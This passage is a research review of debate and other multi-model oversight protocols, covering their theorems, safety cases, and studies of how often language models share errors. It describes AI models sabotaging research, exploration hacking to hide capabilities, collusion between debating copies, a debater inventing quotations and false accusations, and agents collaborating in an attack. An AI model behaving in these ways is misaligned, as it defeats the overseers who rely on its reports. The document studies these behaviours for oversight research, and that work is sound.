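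Alice may lose if she has only unstable arguments for a true claim, but instability does not help her win with a false one. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

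The three debate theorems require quite different things of an honest debater.

| Protocol | Honest play | Computing power | Human judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Tell the truth and find the false part of any lie | Unlimited on both sides | A fixed procedure, applied without error |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Carry out or check every step of a written argument | Polynomial for the honest side, unlimited for its opponent | A black box whose answers may be random but are predictable on average |
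| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Alice answers every subclaim correctly; Bob gives probabilities she can't tell from the truth | An honest Bob needs a limited multiple of Alice's | A black box, used for the last subclaim and treated as correct |

### Refereed learning and access to the truth

In refereed learning, two provers help a learner choose the more accurate of two models. Canetti and colleagues call a prover honest if it runs the prescribed algorithm. If that algorithm requires true values, a prover that reports wrong ones by mistake still counts as dishonest.

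The protocols described earlier use random sample points, which are enough if the learner can tolerate a small absolute error. Random points don't help if the models differ on only one input in a billion and that difference matters. The learner then has to sample from the inputs on which the models disagree, but these are too rare for it to find alone, and it can't trust either prover to choose them.

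The procedure starts by getting a reliable count of the inputs on which the two models disagree. Suppose there are about a million possible inputs, each a string of 20 bits, and the models disagree on 12 of them. Prover A falsely claims 13, with seven in the first half of the list and six in the second. The learner checks that these add up and asks prover B which half is wrong. A must then split its count for that half, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds one input remains, and the learner runs both models on it to check A's claim about it. The provers then swap roles so that A can challenge B's count. This procedure is almost the same as the debate about primes.

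Once the learner knows that the models disagree on 12 inputs, it can draw one of them at random. It picks a number from 1 to 12, say seven, and asks for the seventh of these inputs. It then uses the halving protocol again to confirm that exactly six of them come before the one it received. After enough draws, the learner compares the models' predictions with the true values and chooses the model that was right more often.

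The formula in the proof gives about 21,000 draws for 95% confidence that the chosen model's error rate is at most 10% higher than the better model's. The provers can look up all the values needed for these draws. As in the simpler protocols, the learner needs to make only one query itself, to settle the provers' first disagreement.

The learner needs that one query because one honest prover is not enough if the learner has no way to check a disputed fact. Canetti and colleagues show this with a simple argument. They choose one of the two models at random and treat it as the truth. The honest prover reports that this model makes no errors. A dishonest prover follows the same algorithm but pretends that the other model is the truth. Their reports are the same except that the models are swapped, so the learner can't tell which prover is honest until it sees the true value of an input on which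 the models differ. If it can't choose which inputs to check and must wait for random examples, it may need about a million of them to find a difference that affects one input in a million.

Provers that know nothing about the models in advance may have to run them on a number of inputs that grows exponentially with input length. Under standard assumptions about hard problems, even full access to the models' code does not avoid this in general. The work becomes manageable in special cases, such as models that depend on only a few known bits of the input.

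### Whether training produces honest play

The debate theorems prove that honest play wins, but a trained model may not play honestly. Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

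The developer would have to defend four claims: that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time, that this remains true after deployment, and that the remaining errors cannot cause a disaster.

Learning to play well is already a hard condition to meet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof constructs an honest Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the truth. They note that nobody can run this procedure, because finding the truth would take exponential computing power. Ordinary training would have to find a similar Bob using only the game's rewards. Buhl and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for solving games small enough to write out as a table, but concede that this is weak evidence for debate.

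A capable model might also avoid certain arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that he didn't want humans to learn about. Buhl and colleagues want guarantees that the models are not passing up large rewards in this way, but say nobody yet knows how to get such guarantees. They suggest, among other things, continuing to train Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that she was not holding back.

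Even debaters who played perfectly would give correct answers only if the judge rewarded them. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones would not. If a model believes that 91 is prime, training could correct it if an opposing debater challenged the claim before a competent judge, but an opponent with the same weights may well share the belief. Some truths may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment will work. A false argument might also use one word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss this.

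The developer would continue the debates and the training after deployment. It would also debate each paper several times before using it, and reject any paper that failed even once. Repeating the debate would not help if the debaters and the judge shared a mistaken belief. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques", but they think further research could make it much stronger.

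### Later replies

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after its developers have built it. In industries such as aviation, engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly meets this criticism because it covers both training and use. However, it starts from a proposed training method rather than a survey of possible harms.

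*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper never formally analysed its game, and that the 2025 game depends on a state nobody can observe. The second objection seems to apply more to the proof than to the game, because the payoffs in the 2025 protocol depend on Bob's probabilities and on human judgement, while the proof needs the unobservable state to construct the honest Bob.

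Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether it is realistic to assume that two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They offer single-prover protocols, which need no honest opponent. One kind works for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If a result can survive errors in 1% of judgements, a prover has to falsify more than 1% of them to change it, and checking 300 at random would catch at least one false judgement 95% of the time. The full protocol also has to stop the prover from changing its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check.

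This does not work for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol can handle all computations that consult a black box. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. For example, a single misplaced comma in a legal contract may cost millions, so the reader still needs an honest opponent to point it out.

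## How often language models make the same mistakes

A second model can expose a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. To estimate how often two models make the same mistakes, researchers ask both the same questions and compare their wrong answers. Most use multiple-choice tests, which make it easy to tell whether two wrong answers match.

### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two models agree is a misleading measure of shared mistakes, because good models agree mostly by being right. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. They also agree by chance on some questions that both get wrong. On a question with four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones pick the same one a third of the time.

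A better measure, agreement when both err, covers only the questions that both models get wrong and gives the share on which they chose the same wrong option. It ignores how many such questions there are, however. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that reflects both:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

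Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the proportion of questions on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the proportion expected from independent models. If the models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and every question has $m$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}.$$

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its first choice.

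This table compares three invented pairs of models on 1,000 four-option questions. Every model is right on 800 of them.

| | Pair 1 (independent) | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Same wrong option | 13 | 24 | 60 |
| Agreement when both err | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Same answer, right or wrong | 653 | 664 | 760 |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

When both models err, pairs 2 and 3 agree equally often, but overall pair 3 gives the same wrong answer two and a half times as often as pair 2. A customer who hired two models as servers would care most about the second row, because the errors it covers cause no dispute.

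### Hundreds of models on the same tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers behind two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

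Chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

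When two models on Hugging Face were both wrong, having the same developer raised their rate of agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer raised it by only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with agreement rising by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, differing on about four in 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

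Goel and colleagues found the same link with accuracy in another way. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, both on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic subjects, and on a set of reasoning tasks. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so they don't necessarily share more errors in total, but replacing two servers with more accurate ones reduces shared errors by less than the improvement in accuracy suggests.

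### Hard questions and tempting answers

Both studies use a baseline that treats all questions as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even independent programs fail together on hard inputs, so some of the excess agreement may come from difficulty alone.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* by reanalysing the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the 2025 study.

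However, the method has to estimate how hard each question is from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models looked almost independent, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. Their similarity showed only when the analysis included models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

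They conclude that the HELM data can't settle the matter. In a more detailed version of the analysis on Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters. These matched the models' developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects, so some of the similarity there seems to come from shared origins.

Jo and colleagues estimated a difficulty for each answer option, not just for each question, so their measure of difficulty includes how tempting each wrong option is. If nearly every model took 91 for a prime, they would attribute the error to the question. A customer would get the same wrong answer whether the error was attributed to the question or to the models, but using a different model helps only against errors that some models don't make.

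### Forecasts of the same events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast $p$ minus the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

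Part of that correlation comes from the outcomes. Suppose two perfect forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. Both are off by $-0.5$ when it lands heads and by $+0.5$ when it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 1 although neither has made a mistake. If $q$ is the true probability of an event, then

$$p - o = (p - q) + (q - o),$$

and the second part is identical for every forecaster.

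Nobody knows $q$, but we can roughly estimate the size of the second part from the Metaculus crowd's forecasts. The crowd's mean squared error was 0.084, while the models' ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. If we treat the crowd's forecasts as the true probabilities and subtract 0.084 from the variances and covariances of the models' errors, the mean correlation falls from 0.77 to about 0.5.

The true figure could be higher, since the crowd makes mistakes too and some of the 0.084 is not luck. But the models were given only the question and some background, while the crowd could follow the news, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect missing information rather than shared misjudgement. The calculation also assumes that the models hadn't learned the outcomes in training, and Spiro suspects that they had for 27% of the questions. A correlation of 0.5 is still substantial, but it leaves much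 more room for one model to correct another than 0.77 does.

Models' predictions also appear to be more alike than people's. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.855 for groups of models and 0.387 for groups of people.

### Copies of one model and mixtures of several

The studies so far mostly compare different models, but Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how often copies of one model fail together. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players hint at each other's cards. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions. In one, a hint about colour meant "play this card" and a hint about rank meant "keep it"; the other reversed these meanings. The models read the opening rounds of 250 games and judged which convention each player followed. Because there were only two possible answers, copies that misjudged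 the same player always gave the same wrong answer.

This table covers only players who had received at least one hint, so that the models had some information to use, except in the last column, which covers all players. That column compares the number of times all three models were wrong with the number predicted from difficulty and the models' accuracy. A value of 1 means that these two factors explain all the joint failures.

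| Three observers | One is wrong | All three are wrong | All three, if independent | Joint failures relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 0.92 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.19 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.37 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.66 |
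| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.02 |

From GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5, the error rate of one copy fell by nearly two thirds, but the rate at which all three copies failed fell by less than half. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three other copies all made the same mistake 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. A second copy of Opus 5.5 would have answered differently in at most 22% of those cases.

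Difficulty explains most of these joint failures. The rest is specific to the model and is larger for more accurate models, up to Opus 5.5, whose copies fail together 66% more often than difficulty predicts. Mixing models removes this model-specific part. A team of different Claude models failed together less often than three copies of Opus 5.5, even though its members were less accurate. But they still failed together 15 times as often as independent observers would. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated difficulty from the answers of the five models they tested, so some of what they count as difficulty may be a weakness that all five share.

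People also fail together on hard questions. In three collections of human judgements, Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people were all wrong between 2.7 and 39 times as often as independent judges would have been.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports a similar pattern across several tests. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of different sizes from one family, and 0.47 for models from different families. Most of the drop in correlation came from using more than one model, and using different families added little. On 30 competition maths problems, a vote among 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while a vote among four different models was right 70% of the time. Liu found that mixing models still helped when they were equally accurate, so including a stronger model doesn't fully explain the difference.

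Copies of one model sometimes disagree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took 17 wrong answers to trivia questions, nine from DeepSeek and eight from Claude Sonnet, and asked the same model each question three more times. All three new answers repeated the mistake in six cases. In the other 11, at least one new answer did not support it. Seventeen mistakes are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a second copy can sometimes be useful.

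### Votes and judges

Voting among models often does worse than choosing the best one. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, compared seven models on 555 four-option questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.285. A vote was right on 88.6% of questions and the best model on 95.3%, but at least one model was right on all but one question (99.8%). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same ordering for 15 models, with 84.3% for a vote, 90.5% for the best model and 98.4% for at least one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

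The last figure in each set is the upper limit for a referee that could always recognise the right answer. It overestimates how often at least one model would be honest, because a lucky guess counts as right even if the model can't defend it. If fifteen models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Without a way to check answers, collecting more of them may not help. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling with 25 times the computation needed for a single answer did not consistently improve accuracy across five tests.

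A judge can share errors with the models it judges, just as a referee can run the same faulty software as the servers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

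A panel of judges may not solve this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that in up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another when the judges' votes were treated as independent, but not when the test allowed for correlated votes. Of the panels tested, those that mixed leading commercial models with publicly downloadable ones gave the most independent information.

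### Why the errors overlap

Companies train their models on much the same public text, so a false belief that is common on the internet can end up in all of them. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested how this might work by training very small models on data in which half the answers were false. The models preferred the true answer over a false one 47% of the time when all the false answers followed a single wrong rule, and 90% of the time when the false answers followed ten different wrong rules.

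With ten rules, the models still gave more than half of the probability to false answers, but spread it over many of them. If those false answers were equally likely, two copies would give the same wrong answer about 4% of the time, compared with 27% for the single rule. Consistent errors in the training data are therefore much more dangerous for a pair of servers than the same number of scattered ones, at least in models this small.

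Spiro offers weaker evidence that models inherit errors from people. Human forecasters working before ChatGPT appeared tended to be wrong in the same subject areas as later models. The correlation was 0.87, but it is based on only five subject areas and could be due to chance.

Distillation, or training one model on another's output, could pass on errors more directly. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly for this reason, but a company can also train on a competitor's output. Either distillation or a common base model might explain why text-unicorn and Palmyra are so alike. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested distillation directly.

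Later stages of training may also make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. Architecture seems to matter less. Models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, didn't appear different enough to solve the problem of shared mistakes.

The prompt can cause shared errors too. When a Hanabi player had received no hint, Opus 5.5 chose the convention labelled "A", which the prompt listed first, 89% of the time. Beaumaster and Schrater countered this bias by swapping the labels for half the copies in each team. The teams still did worse than they would have with independent errors.

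Finally, some shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, including one where the key listed B and every model chose D. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found 172 questions about writing systems on which four models gave the same wrong answer. In 75 of these, the models answered that a script was used for religion and the key listed the opposite, and a key could easily be wrong about that.

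Errors in a test's answer key can also make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models err independently on a four-option test whose key is wrong for 2% of questions. If each model is really right 60% of the time, they give the same answer on 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong, which is close to chance. If each is right 95% of the time, that figure is 87%, because both models actually answered most of those questions correctly. CAPA rises from 0.01 at 60% accuracy to 0.26 at 95%. Key errors probably explain little of what Goel and colleagues found, since their models were far from perfect on MMLU-Pro. With ten options and 70% accuracy, the same rate of key errors would raise CAPA only to 0.03.

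### From short questions to long arguments

Nearly all of these results concern short answers. Goel et al. and Jo et al. both regard measuring similarity in free text as an unsolved problem.

Liu's results suggest that how often models make the same mistakes varies greatly with the type of question. The four models in the main panel were Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5.

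| Test | Type of answer | All four gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition maths) | Open | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | Open | 0.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Open | 1.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | Open | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Multiple choice | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Multiple choice | 14.3% |

Tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys are more likely to explain the high figure for MMLU-Pro than the cause Liu gives, that its ten-option format forces wrong answers to coincide. Four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only once in 729 times. Grading problems are also possible, because the panel's vote was right on only 46% of MMLU-Pro and 37% of GPQA, surprisingly low for these models. Liu traced some of the shared errors on GPQA to habits that all four models had,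 such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

Programs are longer than test answers but still easy to compare. When all the programs in Liu's panel behaved identically on a set of trial inputs, 4.8% of them failed the final tests, compared with 47% when the programs behaved differently. Agreement was good evidence that a program was correct, but it didn't rule out a shared bug.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make copies of a model less likely to fail together. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens on each Hanabi answer, but it was no more accurate about players who had received hints, and its copies failed together about as often as before.

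The longer an argument is, the more chances two models have to make the same mistake, as well as to disagree. If an argument has 20 essential steps and the models have a 1% chance of making the same mistake at each, the chance that at least one shared mistake goes undetected is 18%.

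## What two copies of one model can expose in a debate

Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by self-play, in which one AI model plays both sides. The two debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Giving both sides the same weights makes them equally strong.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to debate a copy of itself. One copy, Alice, solves a maths problem, and the other, Bob, criticises the solution. The two have different prompts, and neither can read the other's private reasoning. A weaker model then judges whether Alice's answer is right. It votes eight times, and if six votes go to Alice, Alice gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Training on both rewards updates the same set of weights.

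Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that their 2023 theorems justify self-play, because the debater arguing for the right answer can get the larger expected reward. Irving and colleagues worried that training might cycle. Two honest debaters could forget how to expose lies, and one could then start lying again and win for a while. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching each role against earlier and later versions of the other, and saw no clear sign of them.

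The best argument for identical copies is that Bob knows whatever Alice knows. If she knows her answer is false, so does he, and he gets a higher reward for saying so. A different model might not know the fact that would expose her, especially if it is older or weaker. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers its network computes. They expect this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

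The argument is about lies, though. A copy with all of Alice's knowledge also has all of her false beliefs.

### One question and five kinds of error

An invented debate about whether Isaac Newton was born in the year Galileo died shows which errors Bob can expose. The correct answer is no, but mixing two calendars can make it seem to be yes. Galileo died on 8 January 1642 on the Gregorian calendar, which Italy had adopted, and Newton was born on 25 December 1642 on the Julian calendar, which England still used and which was ten days behind. On the Gregorian calendar, Newton was born on 4 January 1643, the year after Galileo died. On the Julian calendar, Galileo died on 29 December 1641, the year before Newton was born.

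Alice answers yes, Bob criticises her answer, and the judge can look up a simple fact.

| Why Alice answers yes | What the judge sees | Can debate expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip: she subtracts ten days from Newton's birthday instead of adding them | Two calculations with different results | Yes |
| Lie: she knows the answer is no | Bob's objection that the calendars differed | Yes, if Bob tries to win |
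| False belief: the model thinks England had already switched calendars | Agreement, or quibbles about something else | No, unless the judge knows when England switched |
| Author's oversight: the model forgets the calendars when it answers but remembers them when it checks | Bob's objection that the calendars differed | Yes, if Bob criticises Alice's answer |
| Oversight in every role: the model knows about the calendars but never thinks of them here | Agreement, or quibbles about something else | No, unless the judge asks about calendars |

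A lie may take more than one round to expose. When Bob objects that the calendars differed, Alice can lie again and say that England had already switched. Bob knows this is false, but that helps little unless the judge can look up the date of the switch (1752) or follow an argument that establishes it.

If the model forgets the calendars only when it answers, two copies that answered separately would both say yes, and a referee comparing their answers would find no dispute. Bob can expose the error only if the debate requires him to criticise Alice's answer even when he would have given the same one. This is one advantage of debate over refereed delegation, where the servers have no separate role as critics.

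When Bob finds nothing wrong, the help he needs from the judge depends on why. If the model hasn't thought of the calendars, a judge who asks which one each country used will get the right facts from either copy. If the model believes that England had already switched, both copies will confidently answer that question wrong, and the judge would need to already know the right answer or look it up.

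### Defending an answer the model does not believe

In the debate format that Irving and colleagues proposed, debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. Some experiments assign the answers instead. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measured a judge's accuracy when each model debated a copy of itself, with one copy defending the right answer and the other the wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, an organiser can assign the answers without knowing which is right, by giving one to each copy. An open question may have so many possible answers that neither copy is assigned the right one.

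Assigning "no" to Bob may be enough to expose an oversight, because he has to look for a reason and may think of the calendars. It helps less if the model believes England had already switched, because Bob then has to defend an answer he thinks is false. He might invent a record that dates Newton's birth to 1643, and Alice could truthfully reply that no such record exists, which would leave the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

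But Bob could also bluff by claiming that England still used the old calendar. If the judge looked it up, she would find that the claim was true. Assigning sides can therefore expose even a false belief that both copies hold, if Bob happens to guess the right objection and the judge can check it.

If the judge can't check, Alice probably has the advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they held, although their arguments were rated higher in quality in pairwise comparisons when they argued against their beliefs. The questions were subjective, so this is only indirect evidence about factual ones.

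### The limit on what copies can expose

Let $M_r$ be the set of errors that the model can point out in role $r$, such as answering, criticising or defending an assigned side. Let $J$ be the set that the judge can find from its own knowledge, including by asking the debaters the right question. Two copies can then expose at most the errors in

$$J \cup \bigcup_r M_r.$$

When the servers are copies of one model, assuming that at least one is honest means assuming that the model, in at least one of its debate roles, can find the flaw. More copies make it more likely that one will raise an objection the model can find, but they don't increase the range of errors it can detect. A different model would add errors that only it can detect. Training may also extend the range, since self-play can make the model a better critic.

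An error inside the set can still get past the judge if Bob fails to raise it, the judge doesn't believe him, or Alice hides it in an obfuscated argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

### Whether models criticise better than they write

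A second copy is most useful if models often notice mistakes as critics that they can't avoid as authors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) separates three abilities: writing a good answer, telling good answers from bad ones, and describing what is wrong with a bad one. A debater needs the third ability and must also convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong when trained with the true answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

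There is good evidence that models can find some of their own errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to hard maths problems. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so each model must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

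The gap may be narrower for factual questions like the one about Newton. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they could verify some facts they couldn't produce, but only when their exposure to a fact in training fell within a certain range. It also cites earlier work that found no gap on a set of ordinary factual questions.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a solver kept trying until a verifier accepted its answer. For example, if the solver is right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, about 78% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of eight points. If the verifier accepted only 30% of wrong answers, the gain would be 17.5 points.

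Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from using a verifier in a different family. The models that were best at solving the problems were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they or another model in their family had written it. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from two older families. The easy mistakes may therefore be gone before a second copy checks the answer, leaving mostly those that the model can't find in any role.

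A single model can learn both to write proofs and to criticize them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that looks for faults in its own mathematical proofs before submitting them. The system's verifier also reported faults that did not exist, so the developers added a check on whether each reported fault was real.

### When the mistake is the model's own

A model may also treat an error differently depending on whose it appears to be. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer. It defines a model's blind spot as the relative drop in recovery when the error is in the model's own reply. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average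 for 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

The models had the knowledge to correct these errors but often didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with their own errors. Tsui traces the difference to training data, because ordinary examples of good answers rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it.

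Tsui had planted these errors. When Tsui instead took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A critic with a reason to look for faults would probably catch more, since the user's message in Tsui's example only states a question and a wrong answer. Still, the model may be unable to find most of these errors, whether as author or as critic.

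Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar effect when ten models rated code and other actions. In a new conversation, models rated a passing piece of code higher than a failing one 99% of the time. When a model rated code it had just written, this fell to 89% if the rating came in the same reply and 92% if it came in the next one. More time to reason didn't consistently help. Simply telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference.

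This is encouraging for debate between copies. Bob normally sees Alice's answer in a new conversation, presented as somebody else's work, so he should avoid most of this leniency. A model that criticises its own answer in the same conversation lacks that protection.

### Shared ignorance and shared aims

Bob may also keep quiet about a flaw he has noticed. Like servers, debaters can agree on a wrong answer through correlated errors or collusion, and the judge sees the same agreement either way. Copies that both missed the flaw have nothing to reveal, but copies that share an aim, such as getting the judge to accept a false answer, may both know about the flaw and say nothing.

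The judge could ask another copy, outside the debate, which calendar England used in 1642. A wrong answer would suggest that the model doesn't know, unless that copy was lying too. If the copy answered correctly, the debaters must have either hidden the fact or not thought of it.

The rewards are supposed to remove any reason for Alice and Bob to cooperate. If Alice receives $r$, Bob receives $1-r$, so no deal can leave both better off. They could take turns winning, but each would average 0.5, the same as in an even contest, and either could do better by breaking the deal. Such debates are usually called zero-sum, although here the rewards add up to 1.

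Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest. They rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that could be used to check for it, so two liars with consistent stories could both collect the reward. *PROVE* (2026) shows a similar problem with an apparently sensible reward, which gives a reviewer ten points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work. If 80% of the work is correct, accepting everything earns eight points on average and rejecting everything earns two. Agents that learn from this feedback drift towards accepting work without evidence. In debate, by contrast, Bob gets nothing if Alice wins every vote.

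A zero-sum reward may still fail to stop the two copies, Alice and Bob, from colluding. Their rewards add up to 1 whether or not they expose each other's lies, so a model that cared about the total, or about something outside the game, would lose nothing by cooperating. Training discourages this only if Bob sometimes tells the truth and earns more for it. Exploration hacking, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap in their safety case, could prevent that. Irving and colleagues also describe how a capable Alice could hack the debate software so that both debaters win forever.

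Running copies separately may not stop them from acting together either. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents collaborated in an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did. After enough training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because right answers won more debates. They did not test whether the reward for winning could also override an aim that the model had acquired in earlier training, which would probably be much harder than overriding an instruction in a prompt.

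The reward also overrode a prompt that told Bob to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Because his reward opposed Alice's, he had as much reason to invent errors in her solutions as to expose real ones. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did and instead quibbled over the wording of the problem. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question.

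Some researchers question whether debaters should be opponents. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can learn less well from competing debaters than from cooperating ones. Cooperation might suit two copies whose only shared flaw is ignorance, since one could concede that the other's answer is correct without being penalized. But if both copies wanted to deceive the judge, cooperation would remove the only incentive one has to expose the other.

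## Experiments on debate with the same and with different models

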